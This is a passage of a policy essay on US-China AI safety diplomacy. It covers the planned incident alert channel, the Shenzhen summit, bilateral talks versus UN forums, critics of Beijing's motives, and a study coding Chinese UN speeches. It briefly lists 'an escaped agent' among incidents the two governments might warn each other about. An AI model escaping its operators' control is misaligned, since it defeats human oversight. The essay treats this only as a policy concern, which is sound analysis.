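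The definition of an incident matters a great deal for weapons. If it includes a company blocking a user who seems to be working on a pathogen, there could be many alerts, and some would expose scientists who had done nothing wrong. If only an outbreak counts, the alert comes too late. The two countries could agree more easily to report the theft of a powerful model's weights, since both would want to know that a third party had them, although the thief might work for one of the two.

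The dialogue could also more directly address the issues that the company frameworks cover. The two governments plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Bessent expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on models. China's public summary mentioned only risks and benefits.

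### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It mentions no decision on AI or session of the dialogue.

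BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish these guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The evidence for an agreement is thin, because BigGo is a news aggregator and the official Chinese account does not mention one. Even if the leaders agreed, nobody has said what the guardrails are.

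There seems to be no public report that the AI dialogue held its November session. Officials may have met quietly, or the meeting may have been postponed. In the trade part of the same talks, China's commerce ministry announced that a new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on November 13 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Ng also quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thought the two sides might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. The *Qiushi* essay that same week gave similar advice for AI.

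The agreement still has some value. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability between the two countries more durable. A channel that officials have already tested is useful in an emergency, even if they never agree on anything else. But two months after the announcement, there was no public evidence that this one worked.

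### Two countries or all of them

Chinese officials see no conflict between dialogue with the United States and the UN. In one answer on September 28, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun affirmed both the UN's central role and China's willingness to keep talking to the United States about AI, Xinhua reported. Asked on November 16 about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Mao said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service.

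Beijing thus accepts an arrangement between two countries that includes China and objects to one among ten that doesn't. Although this looks like simple self-interest, the two can fairly be distinguished by their effect on other countries. No other country loses anything if Washington warns Beijing that someone has stolen a model, but an agreement about supply chains may well affect what outsiders can buy.

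The distinction weakens if the two governments start to agree on tests. Companies in their countries make nearly all of the most capable models, so a joint standard would in practice apply to much of the world, and countries such as Brazil and Nigeria would have had no part in writing it. Xue Lan's principle of equal participation would rule out such a standard, just as it rules out one from Anthropic.

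A joint standard would also widen coverage more than any other current proposal, because Washington and Beijing have authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It could later extend to other countries. American and Soviet diplomats agreed on a text for the Biological Weapons Convention before most other governments signed it. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree on a set of tests and take it to the convention's members, who could then change it, but neither government has said it intends to.

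For now, bilateral talks may be the only route that includes the United States. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed global rules that could constrain AI. It is hard to fault China for talking to Washington directly when Washington won't accept the wider forum. But the more the two countries settle between themselves, the less accurate it will be to call the UN the "main channel".

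### Does Beijing's position serve its interests?

Several critics think China supports the UN mainly out of self-interest. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls Beijing's efforts "largely self-serving" and argues that China wants to catch up in AI and spread illiberal values. It cites Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants foreign models, chips, talent and research because it needs them at this stage. Xi has complained about governments that stretch national security too far, which The Strategist interprets as an attack on American limits on technology sales. It points out that China restricts its own exports of rare earths.

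Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, has a different concern, which is control at home. Chinese proposals stress sovereignty and cooperation between states, give little room to anyone outside government, and promise nothing on free expression or access to information. Wang adds that China is often reluctant to endorse commitments from meetings outside its preferred forums. In September 2024 it did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and rejected a set of principles on military AI that dozens of countries supported in Seoul. (China and the United States both stayed out of a similar declaration in early 2026.)

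Wang's point about groups outside government is much more relevant here than censorship, which has little to do with whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen. Nonprofits, university researchers and reporters produced most of the independent evidence on how well company safeguards work. If states alone ran the system and decided who could publish, the public might know less about dangerous models than it does now.

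The most systematic study of China's language comes from the University of Lodz in Poland. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, collected 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They sorted passages of the Chinese texts into seven themes, such as development, security and AI, and counted how often two themes occurred in the same passage. AI accounted for 322 of 8,451 coded passages, or 3.8%. These are its overlaps with the other themes:

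| Theme in the same passage as AI | Share of overlaps | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 40% | 165 |
| Governance | 29% | 121 |
| Security | 13% | 54 |
| Society | 9% | 36 |
| Economy | 7% | 29 |
| Hegemony and the West | 2% | 7 |

Chinese diplomats at the UN connect AI with development about three times as often as with security, which fits the work of the organization China founded in Shanghai. Criticism of the West seems to be a small part of what they say about AI, though some of the quotations are sharp. Adding mentions of the United States to that theme raised the overlap only from seven to eight.

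Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China is deliberately vague. They argue that broad principles suit many kinds of government, limit outside scrutiny and leave Beijing free to act at home, and that its diplomats avoid discussing data governance, surveillance and enforcement. The speeches they quote are clearly vague, but it is harder to show by counting passages that this is deliberate. Diplomats from most countries are vague at the UN, and the study doesn't compare China with any of them. It also has no separate theme for weapons of mass destruction, so a passage about pathogens and one about cyber attack could both count as security. The text and the table give different figures for the smallest theme, but the difference is too small to change the overall results.

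The critics make a good case that Beijing's position serves its interests. A UN-centred system would give China a strong voice, please the developing countries whose support it wants and strengthen its case against export controls. Companies still shouldn't be the only judges of their own safety, whether or not China gains from saying so. The critics also have interests. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute gets much of its money from the Australian government, and Amodei competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips he wants to restrict.

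A government's motives matter more when it makes a promise. China says it wants binding verification in biology, and outsiders can't yet test that promise. A government that values secrecy in its laboratories may support verification in general but resist each specific inspection, as China did in part before 2001. China's interests are a fair guide to what it would do next time, just as a company's interests are a fair guide to whether it would keep a promise to pause.

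### Safety cooperation without chips

Chinese officials reply that the United States is the one blocking cooperation, by restricting exports and forming groups that exclude China. In September the commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", ABC News reported. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set the standards.

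Amodei's September call for a global slowdown and continued chip controls shows why this complaint has some merit. If both sides slowed down on those terms, the American lead would last longer. China might still gain from the deal if the danger is as great as Amodei thinks, but it would be asked to take a competitor's word for that.

Lizzi Lee says each country wants to keep the other from getting a technological chokehold on it, so she asked what safety cooperation would look like under such restrictions.

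The answer probably depends on the kind of cooperation. Governments can warn each other about a stolen model or an escaped agent without trading chips. They can also compare methods for testing whether a model helps with pathogens, which takes far less computing power than training one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that isn't sensitive.

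A limit on how powerful models may become would be much harder. To verify it, inspectors would need to know where China's large data centers are and what chips they contain. American officials could use the same information to tighten export controls, so Beijing would have a good reason to refuse inspections even if it intended to comply with the limit. Washington might have to promise not to use inspection data for export controls, or relax some controls in return, and it has offered neither.

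The controls are therefore an obstacle to the most ambitious agreements, but they do little to justify avoiding modest ones. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies negotiated the biological weapons ban with the Soviet Union while restricting computer sales to it.
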